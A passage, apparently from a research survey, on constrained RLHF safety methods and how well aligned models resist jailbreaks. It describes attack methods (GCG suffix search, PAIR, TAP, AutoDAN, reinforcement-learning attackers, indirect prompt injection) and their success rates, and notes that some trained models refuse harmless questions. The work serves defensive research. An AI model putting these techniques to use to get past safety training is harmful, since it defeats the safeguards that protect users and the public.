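E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) − λ · E[ max( c(x, y), 0 ) ]

Costs of +1 and −3 now average to a penalty of 0.5 instead of a cost of −1. If λ can grow without limit, this is equivalent to requiring that no answer to a prompt from D have a positive cost.

In practice, λ never falls. It rises with each batch in proportion to the batch's average of max(c, 0), until it reaches a cap. Strong duality is likely to fail under such a strict rule, so λ isn't an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The model trains on the reward r alone for answers whose cost c is zero or less, and on (r − λ · c) / (1 + λ) for the rest.

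Starting from Alpaca-7B, RePO raised the share of safe answers to 96.1% according to the cost model and 72.0% according to GPT-4. On Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 91.5% and 68.6%, compared with 76.7% and 45.9% for Safe RLHF. RePO also raised the average reward slightly on both models, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it. These are good results for ordinary harmful prompts, but Peng and colleagues did not test jailbreak attacks.

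The odds rule still holds for the ideal RePO model, though RePO can leave a larger margin. If λ reached 10 in the worked example, the odds of the full answer would be about 1 to 3,000, and the jailbreak with k = 19 would raise its probability to only 0.6%. An attack would need a k of about 3,000 to make the full answer as likely as a refusal. A real network may not keep that margin on new wordings.

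### Limits on the worst outcomes

A less absolute option is to limit the average of the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share q of answers, and it has a form that is convenient for training:

CVaR_q(c) = min over η of { η + E[ max(c − η, 0) ] / q }

The best η is the threshold that separates the worst share from the rest. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026), which concerns diffusion models rather than language models, combines the two kinds of average as (1 − w) · E[c] + w · CVaR_q(c). Setting w to 0 gives the ordinary average, and setting it to 1 gives the average over the tail alone.

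*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train one language model that can adapt to different CVaR levels when in use. It also notes that no field that uses CVaR seems to have an accepted procedure for choosing the level. The choice greatly affects how many harmful answers a model can give and still pass. Suppose each harmful answer scores +1, every other answer scores −1, and the worst tenth of answers must average no more than 0. Harmful answers can then make up at most 5% of the total. If jailbreaks are 1% of the prompts, the model could fully comply with every one of them and still pass. If the limit applied to the worst 1% of answers instead, the model could comply with half of them, provided it gave no other harmful answers.

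Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, apply the idea token by token. They criticise Safe RLHF and SACPO for being risk-neutral, and their method, RSA, uses a nested risk measure. In outline, this replaces the expected cost with a recursion:

V(s_t) = ρ( V(s_{t+1}) ), with V equal to the cost when the answer ends

Here s_t is the prompt plus the first t tokens of the answer, and ρ gives bad continuations more weight than a plain average does. If ρ is the plain average, V at the start is the expected cost. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025), which uses the same class of measures, describes them as complex and hard to compute. One reason is that they are not law-invariant, so two models with the same distribution of final costs can have different risk values, depending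 on when in an answer the danger appears. Because the recursion starts from a given prompt, it guards against rare bad answers to that prompt, but not against prompts missing from the training data.

### Limits with statistical confidence

A measured average is only an estimate, so the true average may exceed the limit even when the measured one doesn't. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, allow for this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training they require

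mean(c) + K(δ) · sd(c) ≤ τ

where sd is the standard deviation, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and K(δ) shrinks as the number of samples grows. The trained model then takes a safety test on m held-out prompts, which it passes if mean(c) + t · sd(c) / √m ≤ τ, with t taken from Student's t-distribution. If it fails, the algorithm returns no model at all. Assuming the sample mean is normally distributed, the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ.

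The safety test adds very little protection against individual harmful answers. In the worked example, with 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.018, which lowers the permitted share of full answers from 25% to 24.1%. The training constraint is stricter, because HC-RLHF scales K up to improve the odds of passing the test. With batches of 64 answers, this constraint would lower the permitted share to about 7%. Much of any gain in harmlessness may therefore come from this effectively lower limit.

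In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. That result is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere between zero and about 10%. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged a 3-billion-parameter HC-RLHF model more harmless than its Safe RLHF counterpart 46% of the time and less harmless 29% of the time.

A more basic weakness of the guarantee is that HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that fixed the zero point of Dai and colleagues' scores. An average cost below 0 on HC-RLHF's scale therefore doesn't establish that most answers are safe, or even that any particular answer is. Chittepu and colleagues also state that the guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in use, and that attackers who adapt their prompts can degrade it.

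### Limits on the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) introduces RAD, which compares the trained model's entire distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The requirement is first-order stochastic dominance:

P_π( c > t ) ≤ P_ref( c > t ) for every threshold t

The trained model must not exceed any level of harm more often than the reference model does. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a harm score of −0.5, and the trained model's answers score +1 and −3 equally often. The trained model has the better average (−1), but it fails the test at the threshold t = 0, because half its answers score above 0 and none of the reference model's do.

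RAD enforces this requirement approximately, by comparing quantiles of the two distributions with a method from optimal transport (the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible). Developers can give some quantiles more weight, such as those with the highest costs. In the reported experiments, RAD could improve harmlessness over methods that limit the average cost, and several variants also did better on harmful prompts unlike the training data. These results are encouraging, but unfamiliar prompts are a weaker test than prompts optimised to break the model. The requirement is also less strict when the reference model is less safe.

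### CS-RLHF: a new cost model and a fixed penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) presents CS-RLHF, a method that changes both the cost model and the penalty, and tests it on jailbreaks.

They first argue that harm comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero. In their example, labellers mark two answers as safe but always rank one as more harmful. If the loss contains about twice as many comparisons as safety labels, the more harmful answer's cost is slightly positive when the loss is minimized. This doesn't seem to apply to the loss that Dai and colleagues used, which adds a safety term for both answers to every comparison, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. With equal numbers, and the better answer's cost at −0.9 as in the example, the other answer's cost is −0.45 when the loss is minimized, which still counts as safe.

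Pandit and colleagues use human labels instead of comparisons. They fine-tune the last six layers of Llama 2 7B's chat version, plus a new classification layer, on 2,500 prompt-answer pairs labeled safe or unsafe, including harmful answers to jailbreaks and harmless answers that contain alarming words. Any answer that could assist misuse counts as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. The cost is the estimated probability that an answer is unsafe, with 0.5 as the threshold.

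To compare the two cost models, human experts checked Safe RLHF's answers to 1,000 prompts. The new cost model marked 786 answers as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. Safe RLHF's own cost model marked only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86. The new model raises far fewer false alarms, which should reduce over-refusal. But each model was wrong about 9% of the time when it marked an answer as safe, and a safety limit depends on this kind of error. The new model let through 72 harmful answers and the old one 8.

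The low count for the old model is also odd. Peng and colleagues found that the released first-round cost model scored about 91% of a Safe RLHF model's answers as safe, not 9%. Different prompts, model versions or scoring conventions might explain the gap, but sensitivity to alarming words seems unlikely to explain all of it.

CS-RLHF then trains the language model to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · max( E[ c(x, y) ] − τ, 0 )

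plus the usual KL penalty, with λ fixed throughout. The maximum is outside the average here, whereas in RePO it is inside, so safe answers can still pay for harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues say openly that the objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)".

Their guarantee covers the exact optimum without the KL penalty. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best model under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and gets at least as much reward as the best model within the limit. In the proof, a model that exceeds the limit by more than ε scores below R_max − λε, which is at most 0, while a model within the limit incurs no penalty and is assumed to score at least 0. This requires its expected reward to be non-negative, which the stated conditions don't ensure. Doubling the minimum λ to 2R_max/ε fixes the proof. In practice, they choose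 a moderate λ by experiment and don't use R_max, so the guarantee may not cover the models they trained.

In theory, the fixed penalty doesn't add any protection against attacks either. In the worked example, any fixed λ above 1.55 leads to the same ideal model as the Lagrangian, which gives the full answer 25% of the time, and the jailbreak again raises that to 86%. Any advantage on jailbreaks must come from the cost model, the data or the practical details of training. Pandit and colleagues don't separate the effects of the cost model and the penalty, which they leave to future work. Their tests of λ don't quite fit the theory, because a fixed λ of 30 made all the answers safe but sharply reduced helpfulness. Noisy estimates of the average may have triggered the penalty when the true average was within the limit.

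The jailbreak test used 120 prompts that were not in the training data. Safe RLHF gave unsafe answers to 98 of them (82%) and CS-RLHF to 14 (12%). The difference is large, but the scores appear to come from CS-RLHF's own cost model, which also supplied its training signal. The prompts were a fixed set that nobody optimised against CS-RLHF, and at least one of the published examples is an undisguised request to describe money laundering.

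Human judges compared the models on 1,172 ordinary and jailbreak prompts and found a smaller difference. They rated CS-RLHF more harmless than Safe RLHF 677 times and less harmless 455 times, with 40 ties. They rated it more harmless than SACPO 554 times and less harmless 509 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Pandit and colleagues also offer a guarantee for individual answers when the model is in use. The system draws N candidate answers and returns the one with the highest r − λ · max(c − τ, 0). If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. This works on any prompt, including a jailbreak. In the worked example, the attacked model refuses only 14% of the time, but ten candidates would include at least one refusal 77% of the time, so the chance of a harmful answer would fall from 86% to 23%. In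 their tests with N = 10, CS-RLHF gave safe answers over 90% of the time, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. The selection still relies on the cost model, so a harmful answer that the cost model scores as safe can still be selected.

### Why jailbreaks may be unavoidable

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) give a statistical reason to expect that some attack will always work. They split a prompt into a concept (the information requested) and a query (the way of asking for it). An attacker may change the query but not the concept. Their main assumption is that the concept determines which answers are possible, while the query only changes how likely each one is. They also assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible.

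For a given harmful concept, a model's behaviour is then a list of n probabilities, one for each possible answer. The list is in the "harmful zone" if the harmful answers have a total probability above some small threshold. An attacker of strength ε can move the list a distance of up to ε towards that zone. Su and colleagues prove that such an attacker succeeds with probability at least

1 − γ_s · ( 1 − Φ( a + ε · √(n − 1) ) )

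where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a grows with the number of harmful answers. The quantity γ_s measures how tightly training concentrates models in the part of the safe zone beyond the attacker's reach. Since people can phrase harmful information in a great many ways, n is large, Φ is close to 1, and the bound approaches certainty.

The result depends heavily on γ_s. If Φ is 0.99 and γ_s is 10, the attacker succeeds at least 90% of the time. If γ_s is 100, the lower bound is zero and rules nothing out. Safety training is meant to produce the kind of concentration that a large γ_s represents. The theorem therefore gives a condition under which jailbreaks are unavoidable, but it doesn't show that real models meet it.

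Su and colleagues trace part of the problem to the KL penalty, which ties the trained model to a reference model that still gives harmful answers. The odds formula makes the same point, since no finite penalty reduces a non-zero probability to zero. Their remedy, E-RLHF, changes the penalty for harmful prompts to

β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x_s) )

where x_s is a safer version of the prompt, for instance the original with an instruction to follow ethical standards in front. The trained model still sees x, but the penalty pulls it towards the reference model's answers to x_s.

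A DPO version used GPT-3.5 Turbo to identify the harmful training prompts. Across 11 kinds of test, from direct requests to automated attacks, the average attack success rate on the HarmBench set of harmful requests fell from 42.0% with ordinary DPO to 37.0%. On 100 requests from AdvBench, a similar set, it fell from 28.4% to 20.9%. A general helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The change takes almost no work to make, but more than a third of the HarmBench attempts still succeeded.

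Nobody seems to have combined this change with a cost limit, and the combination could cancel the benefit. Suppose the safer prompt lowers the reference odds in the worked example from 1:1 to 1:9. With λ at 1.55, the probability of the full answer falls to 3.6%, and the jailbreak with k = 19 raises it to 41% instead of 86%. But the average cost is then well below the limit, so an algorithm that adjusts λ would lower λ to 0.45. The probability of the full answer would return to 25%, or 86% under attack. To keep the gain, a developer would also have to tighten τ.

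### Which gaps the remedies close

| Remedy | Safe answers offsetting harmful ones | Cost-model errors | Attacks outside the training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePO | Stops the offsetting | No effect | Larger margin, no guarantee |
| Tail-risk limits, including RSA | Reduce it, depending on the risk measure | No effect | No guarantee |
| HC-RLHF | Little effect | Allows for sampling error only | No guarantee |
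| RAD | Reduces it, relative to the reference model | No effect | Some gains on unfamiliar prompts |
| CS-RLHF training | Still allows it | Fewer false alarms, more missed harm | Gains on 120 fixed prompts |
| Choosing among N answers | Checks each answer separately | No effect | Works if one candidate is safe and the cost model is right |
| E-RLHF | Not a limit on cost | No effect | Modest fall in attack success |

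None of these remedies fully closes the gap between training prompts and attacks. The training limits all use costs on prompts from D, so they don't restrict the model's behavior on jailbreaks that D doesn't contain. Choosing among several answers comes closest, but it depends on the cost model correctly judging text that an attacker has shaped. To cover attacks directly, developers would need to compute the limit over an attack set and correct the cost model with the harmful answers that attacks uncover.

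## What attacks on aligned models have measured

The odds formula describes how an ideal constrained model responds to a jailbreak, so testing how far it holds requires attacking real models. The results bear on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether preference training helps against attacks, whether an explicit limit on harm helps further, and whether either benefit remains when an attacker keeps trying.

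### Ten rounds of automated red-teaming

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small language models (124 million parameters) from scratch, with a score for unwanted text built into the training. They ran separate experiments on offensive language, leaked personal information and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Their most reliable method, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of training text according to its score. The user starts every request with the good marker. Without any attack, conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

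Korbak and colleagues used OpenAI's InstructGPT as the attacker, working from a pool of hand-written adversarial prompts. In each round, their program measured how bad the target's replies to each prompt were and drew four prompts from the pool, favouring those that produced the worst replies. It then asked InstructGPT for 20 more prompts likely to cause the same failure. They ran ten rounds and repeated the procedure ten times for each model and task.

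After ten rounds, conditional training still beat ordinary training by up to a factor of ten on offensive language and personal information. Unlikelihood training, which makes the tokens in bad passages less probable, was the most robust method on offensive language by a wide margin but the least robust on personal information. Better training slowed the attacker a great deal, but with every method that used feedback, harm scores kept rising from round to round and had not clearly leveled off by the tenth.

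The timing of the feedback also mattered. On personal information, the attacker needed ten rounds against a model that received feedback throughout training to do as much damage as it did in one round against a model that received feedback only in fine-tuning. Safe RLHF and similar methods also add feedback late. However, the models tested here were tiny and only continued text, and the scorer that graded their outputs had also supplied the training signal.

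### Preference training against optimised suffixes

The best evidence that preference training helps comes from attacks with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). GCG uses the target model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes it likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 and found that strings optimised on some models also worked on others.

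Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested that claim on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. Each string, which they call a trigger, had to work on the same 25 AdvBench requests. They ran each search for up to 24 hours, or about 1,730 steps on average, compared with 500 in the original work. They used the safety classifier Llama Guard to judge the answers and measured how many percentage points the trigger added to the success rate of the plain requests.

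Triggers transferred poorly and inconsistently between models. Those optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, two models without preference training, worked on a few other models without it. They made almost no difference on the six models trained for safety with RLHF or DPO, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Triggers didn't even transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat.

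Attacking the preference-trained models directly was also hard. After 100 steps, the attack had added 40 points or more on the models aligned by fine-tuning alone, while Llama 2 7B Chat and one of the Starling models were still at zero. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the full search added only 4 points on average, and two of the three triggers produced no harmful answers.

A model can evidently learn to refuse harmful requests without learning to resist attacks. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B to imitate the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat. The copy refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models, but GCG broke it within the first few steps.

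It is less clear that preference optimisation itself made the six models robust. They also differ from the others in their training data, and several had gone through extensive human red-teaming. To isolate the effect of the method, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a single dataset twice, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO. The two versions were about equally easy to break. They suspect, perhaps rightly, that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work properly.

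But comparisons on larger models gave similar results. *STAIR* (2025), a paper on teaching models to reason about safety, scores models from 0 to 1 under two attacks, with 1 the safest. DPO scored 0.04 higher than supervised fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.01 higher on Qwen 2 7B. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), DPO beat supervised fine-tuning in only one of four settings under attack. In one of the others, DPO lowered the attack success rate by 3 points, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 26. So although heavily trained commercial chat models do resist GCG better, the choice of loss function probably explains little of the difference.

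### Other kinds of attack

Some aligned models are vulnerable even to GCG. The DPO model that Su and colleagues used as a baseline refused every plain AdvBench request, but GCG succeeded on 47% of them, and TAP, which uses a language model to search a branching tree of rewordings, succeeded on 61%. The HarmBench version of GCG finds a separate suffix for each request, which is easier than finding one trigger that works for 25, so the attack rather than the model may explain part of the difference from Meade and colleagues' results.

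Llama 2 Chat is a useful case because many people have attacked it. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) reports that GCG had a success rate of only 2% against it. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) compares Llama 2 Chat 7B with Vicuna 7B, which has no preference training, on HarmBench requests under attacks that produce readable text.

| Attack | How it finds prompts | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
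|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompt | Trained model generates prompts | 23.0% | 57.5% |
| PAIR | Language model revises after each failure | 31.5% | 79.0% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves hand-written jailbreaks | 34.5% | 85.5% |
| TAP | Tree search over rewordings | 39.0% | 82.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Builds up a library of strategies | 45.5% | 88.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 65.5% | 89.5% |

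Llama 2 does better than Vicuna in every row, so its resistance extends beyond odd-looking suffixes. But its advantage shrinks as the attacker improves, from 51 points under AutoDAN to 24 under Jailbreak-R1, partly because Vicuna's results have little room to get worse.

Newer models show the same unevenness. Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 50 AdvBench requests, using GPT-5-mini as the judge and checking its verdicts by hand. The model had answered only 2.5% of plain harmful requests from another benchmark, XSTest. Under attack, the average success rate was 34%:

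- AutoDAN: 76%
- CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a coding task: 62%
- DeepInception, which nests it in fictional scenes: 42%
- TAP and Cipher: 40% each
- PAIR and a set of older hand-written jailbreaks: 22% each
- ICA, which puts examples of compliance in the prompt: 2%
- GCG: 0%

With 50 requests per attack, most of these figures could be off by ten points or more, but that can't explain the gap between 0% and 76%. A developer who tested only with GCG would have concluded that the model was secure.

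AutoDAN's high score is also weak evidence that its optimisation works. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) tracked attacks step by step and found that AutoDAN's search barely changed the outcome on most models, whereas GCG's search reduced refusals as it went on. Nearly all of AutoDAN's success came from its hand-written starting prompts. Even fixed templates lowered the share of safe answers from 94.8% to 35.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), but only from 99.8% to 86.5% for Llama 2 7B Chat.

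GCG results seem especially sensitive to the choice of judge. In *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), GCG's success rate on Vicuna 7B ranged from 10% to 91% depending on the judge model, while AutoDAN's stayed at 50% or 51%. But AutoDAN's rate also varied in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024), where it was 39% on Llama 2 7B Chat under the AdvBench judge and 10% under the HarmBench judge. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) could not reproduce some of the published success rates. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons across studies.

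Mia and colleagues also found that a model can plan unsafe actions and still give a safe final answer. They ran the same Llama model as an agent that plans and calls tools, and attacked its planning with a method called TRACE. The share of tasks with unsafe plans rose from 26% to 91%, while the share with harmful final answers went from 13% to 12%. A cost model that scores only the final answer would have missed nearly all of the attack's effect.

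### Whether a limit on harm adds protection

Few researchers have attacked models trained under an explicit safety constraint. Huang et al. and Wachi et al. compared their models by win rates on fixed prompts. Attack tests of SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that uses safety labels, are even harder to find.

Dai and colleagues sorted the successful attacks from their red-teaming of Safe RLHF into four types. In the first, the model gave harmful information while also refusing or criticising it. In the other three, the attacker set up a role or scenario, made the model describe the good side of something harmful, or hid a harmful instruction among several others. They attribute these three to the model's general tendency to follow instructions, which helpfulness training encourages.

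Outsiders have tested Beaver-v1, the first-round Safe RLHF model. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write about 128,000 test questions covering 71 areas of risk. The questions use six styles, including direct requests, role play, false premises and moral dilemmas. Six models answered 24,250 of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the safety of each answer on a five-point scale, and Zhang and colleagues converted the ratings to a score out of 100.

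| Model | Alignment | Crime | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Fine-tuning, no safety training | 37.0 | 56.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Fine-tuning | 54.6 | 68.7 |
| Zephyr 7B | Fine-tuning and DPO | 65.7 | 75.5 |
| Beaver-v1 | Safe RLHF | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | Fine-tuning on shared conversations | 82.4 | 77.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Repeated RLHF and manual red-teaming | 96.5 | 86.9 |

Beaver-v1 is far safer than Alpaca, but no safer overall than Vicuna, which had no cost model or limit. The comparison is imperfect because Beaver-v1 builds on the original Llama and Vicuna on Llama 2. The questions were also not optimised against a particular model. Still, the constraint did not make Beaver-v1 safer than models aligned by simpler means, and Llama 2 Chat did much better without one. Safe RLHF did much worse on Pandit and colleagues' jailbreak prompts.

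Multi-turn conversations gave a more favourable result. Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker on 38,961 human red-teaming dialogues and had it question each model for five turns. Safety scores dropped sharply from one turn to the next less often for Beaver-v1 and Llama 2 Chat than for less aligned models. However, the reward model that assigned the scores was trained partly on PKU-SafeRLHF, preference data from the project that produced Beaver, so it may share some of Beaver's blind spots. *Emulated Disalignment* (2024) also targets a first-round Beaver model, among others, but it alters how the model generates text rather than the prompt.

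*STAIR* comes closest to a controlled test because it compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and SACPO on the same data and the same two starting models. It attacks the trained models with PAIR and with PAP, which rewrites requests as persuasive appeals. AlpacaEval measures helpfulness as a win rate against GPT-4, and InfoFlow measures judgement about private information.

| Model and training | Safety under attack | AlpacaEval | InfoFlow |
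|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 0.41 | 25.6% | 0.42 |
| with fine-tuning | 0.47 | 9.2% | 0.71 |
| with DPO | 0.51 | 15.3% | 0.71 |
| with SACPO | 0.73 | 20.4% | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2 7B, as released | 0.38 | 20.1% | 0.72 |
| with fine-tuning | 0.50 | 8.9% | 0.63 |
| with DPO | 0.50 | 11.5% | 0.68 |
| with SACPO | 0.56 | 17.0% | 0.62 |

SACPO gains 0.22 over DPO on Llama and 0.06 on Qwen, and it keeps more helpfulness on both. These gains are encouraging, but refusals complicate the Llama result. The InfoFlow score fell to almost zero because the model had begun refusing harmless questions that touch on privacy, and a model that refuses more will also resist more attacks.

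The gain is hard to credit to a safety limit, because SACPO doesn't check the average cost against one during training. The table tests a separate safety stage with its own labels and weight. That stage may well be the useful part of constrained alignment, but testing a limit would require comparing models with and without it at the same rate of over-refusal. Nobody seems to have made that comparison under attack.

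Other changes to training can help as much. *STAIR*'s own method trains the model to reason about risk before it answers. After one round of self-improvement, it reached 0.70 on Llama and 0.76 on Qwen, with no cost limit and no jailbreak prompts yet in the self-improvement data. Helpfulness also increased.

### Attackers who keep trying

Most of the success rates so far come from a single method with a fixed budget, but a real attacker can switch methods. *Jailbroken* (2023) found that Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, including some that worked on GPT-4, but an attacker who could use whichever method worked for each request succeeded every time. Mia and colleagues' results imply that someone who could try all nine attacks on Llama 3.1 would break at least 76% of the requests, not 34%, and probably more, since the other attacks may succeed where AutoDAN fails.

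Persisting within a conversation also helps the attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' five-turn tests, the average safety scores of Beaver-v1, Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat fell with every turn. Beaver-v1 had a lower rate of sharp drops, so its safety declined more gradually.

More attempts with a poor attacker don't help much, and they can make a model look safer than it is. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (2024), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning found 22 successful prompts in 200 samples but only 24 in 400, because most of the extra prompts repeated earlier ones. That attacker found almost nothing against a model that had been made safer with DPO, though a gradient-based search still found some successful prompts.

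Attackers have also improved since then. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to converse with its target. It trained only against Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but then succeeded on an average of 81.5% of goals across 12 targets, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4. The best earlier method averaged about 37%. Each goal got one attempt, with a whole conversation counted as one attempt.

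Defenders can't assume that attackers must start again for each new target, even though Meade and colleagues showed that a fixed string optimised on one model usually fails on another. A trained attacker carries over a method instead of a string, and it writes new messages in response to the target's replies. Its success against much larger models suggests that their alignment training leaves similar weaknesses, which an attacker trained with little compute can learn to find.

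## Automated attacks as a source of training prompts

The developer turns an attack into training data by pairing each successful prompt with a refusal or another safe answer. The search for these prompts may run thousands of times and must be repeated as the model changes, so it matters how much compute each prompt takes. If the prompts share a feature, the model may learn to refuse prompts with that feature and little else.

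### Searches that produce text

GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

−log π( target opening | request + suffix )

where the target opening is the first few words of a compliant answer. At each step, the model's gradients give a rough estimate of which token swaps would lower this loss. The program tries about 500 of them, running the model on each, and keeps the best. The result is usually unreadable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that strings optimised on open models have broken closed ones, but as Meade and colleagues found, such transfer is unreliable.

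The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. R2D2, a method from Mazeika and colleagues, keeps a pool of GCG suffixes and updates them while it trains the defender. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model) and 5 backward passes (gradient calculations) for each R2D2 example. This covers only five steps of search. At the same rate, a full 500-step attack would need about 257,000 forward passes.

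R2D2 also protects against a narrow range of attacks. *MixAT* (2025), which compares several kinds of adversarial training, tested an R2D2 version of Zephyr 7B on 40 HarmBench requests. GCG never succeeded, but PAP's persuasive rewrites succeeded on 65% of the requests.

PAIR and TAP search for attacks with a prompted language model instead of gradients. The attacker receives a judge's score for each attempt before making the next, and TAP also prunes the weaker branches of its search. Neither method needs the defender's weights or any training of the attacker, and both produce readable text. PAIR has a budget of twenty queries, according to the title of the paper that introduced it. That takes little compute compared with GCG, but every query runs the attacker, the defender and usually a judge, so generating a large training set still takes a lot of compute.

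The training runs in *MixAT* use PAP instead, because it applies one of 40 fixed persuasion strategies and needs no feedback. Enough PAP prompts for a whole run cost less than $1. Against a Zephyr model trained on these prompts alone, PAP succeeded on 2.5% of requests and TAP on 5%, but GCG still succeeded on 55%. This is nearly the reverse of the R2D2 result, since each model mostly resisted the kind of text it had trained on.

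### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute to train, but then writes each new prompt with only the compute needed to generate a few sentences. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. They started from a model without safety training because a safety-trained one might refuse to write attacks.

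They split the job in two. A language model first produces a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no criterion that a grader can check. The attacker then learns to reach those goals, with five attempts at each during training. Its reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length

R_success measures the harm in the defender's answer. R_example keeps the first attempt close to a sample prompt for the goal, and R_diversity penalises later attempts that resemble earlier ones. R_length discourages padding, which the attacker could otherwise use to make its prompts look different. Because the terms are multiplied together, a high score on one can't make up for a score near zero on another.

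The diversity term needs some care. Embeddings are vectors that represent a text's meaning, and comparing them directly would reward a change of subject as much as a change of tactic. Beutel and colleagues therefore remove the part of each prompt's embedding e(p) that the goals account for, using a projection matrix P, and compare what is left:

e_style(p) = e(p) − e(p)P

R_diversity = 1 − max over earlier prompts p′ of similarity( e_style(p), e_style(p′) )

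The attackers were tested on 654 held-out goals, with ten attempts at each. A diversity score of zero means the prompts are all alike.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with a general novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Trained on specific goals, one attempt each | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
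| Full method with style diversity | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's attacks succeed somewhat less often but are much more varied. Results differed a lot between training runs, especially with the novelty bonus. Beutel and colleagues did not retrain a defender on the prompts, so the table describes candidate training data but not the effect of training on it.

### Why success alone makes a poor training set

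An attacker trained only to succeed would fill a dataset with near-copies of one prompt. The defender could learn to refuse that pattern and still fail against other attacks.

A prompt may also count as successful even if the answer doesn't meet the attack's original goal. The success rates in the table come from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier for unsafe text. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the answers met the specific goals, the success rate fell from 96% to zero for the attacker trained only for success, from 89% to 15% for the one-attempt method, and to 3% for the multi-attempt methods.

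The reward helps explain this. R_success is the average of the moderation score and the goal-specific score, so an attacker that ignores the goal can still earn half the maximum. An average safety limit has the same weakness, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Multiplying the two scores would remove this credit, but the attacker might then earn too little reward to learn from at first. In separate tests with indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, success was measured only by the goal-specific grader, and the full method met 35% of the goals.

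Drift can make the training label wrong. If a prompt no longer contains a harmful request but the developer still pairs it with a refusal, the defender learns to refuse a harmless prompt. A valid training prompt must keep the harmful request and elicit an answer that is actually harmful.

An attacker can also get reward for text that the judge scores incorrectly. Beutel and colleagues describe this as an open problem, with only anecdotal evidence that narrower criteria help. It is a particular risk in constrained alignment, where the cost model is the obvious judge because the developer already has one. An attacker rewarded by the cost model would learn to elicit harmless answers that the cost model scores as harmful. It would get no reward for harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe, so developers would need a separate judge to find those.

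### Topic diversity and refusals

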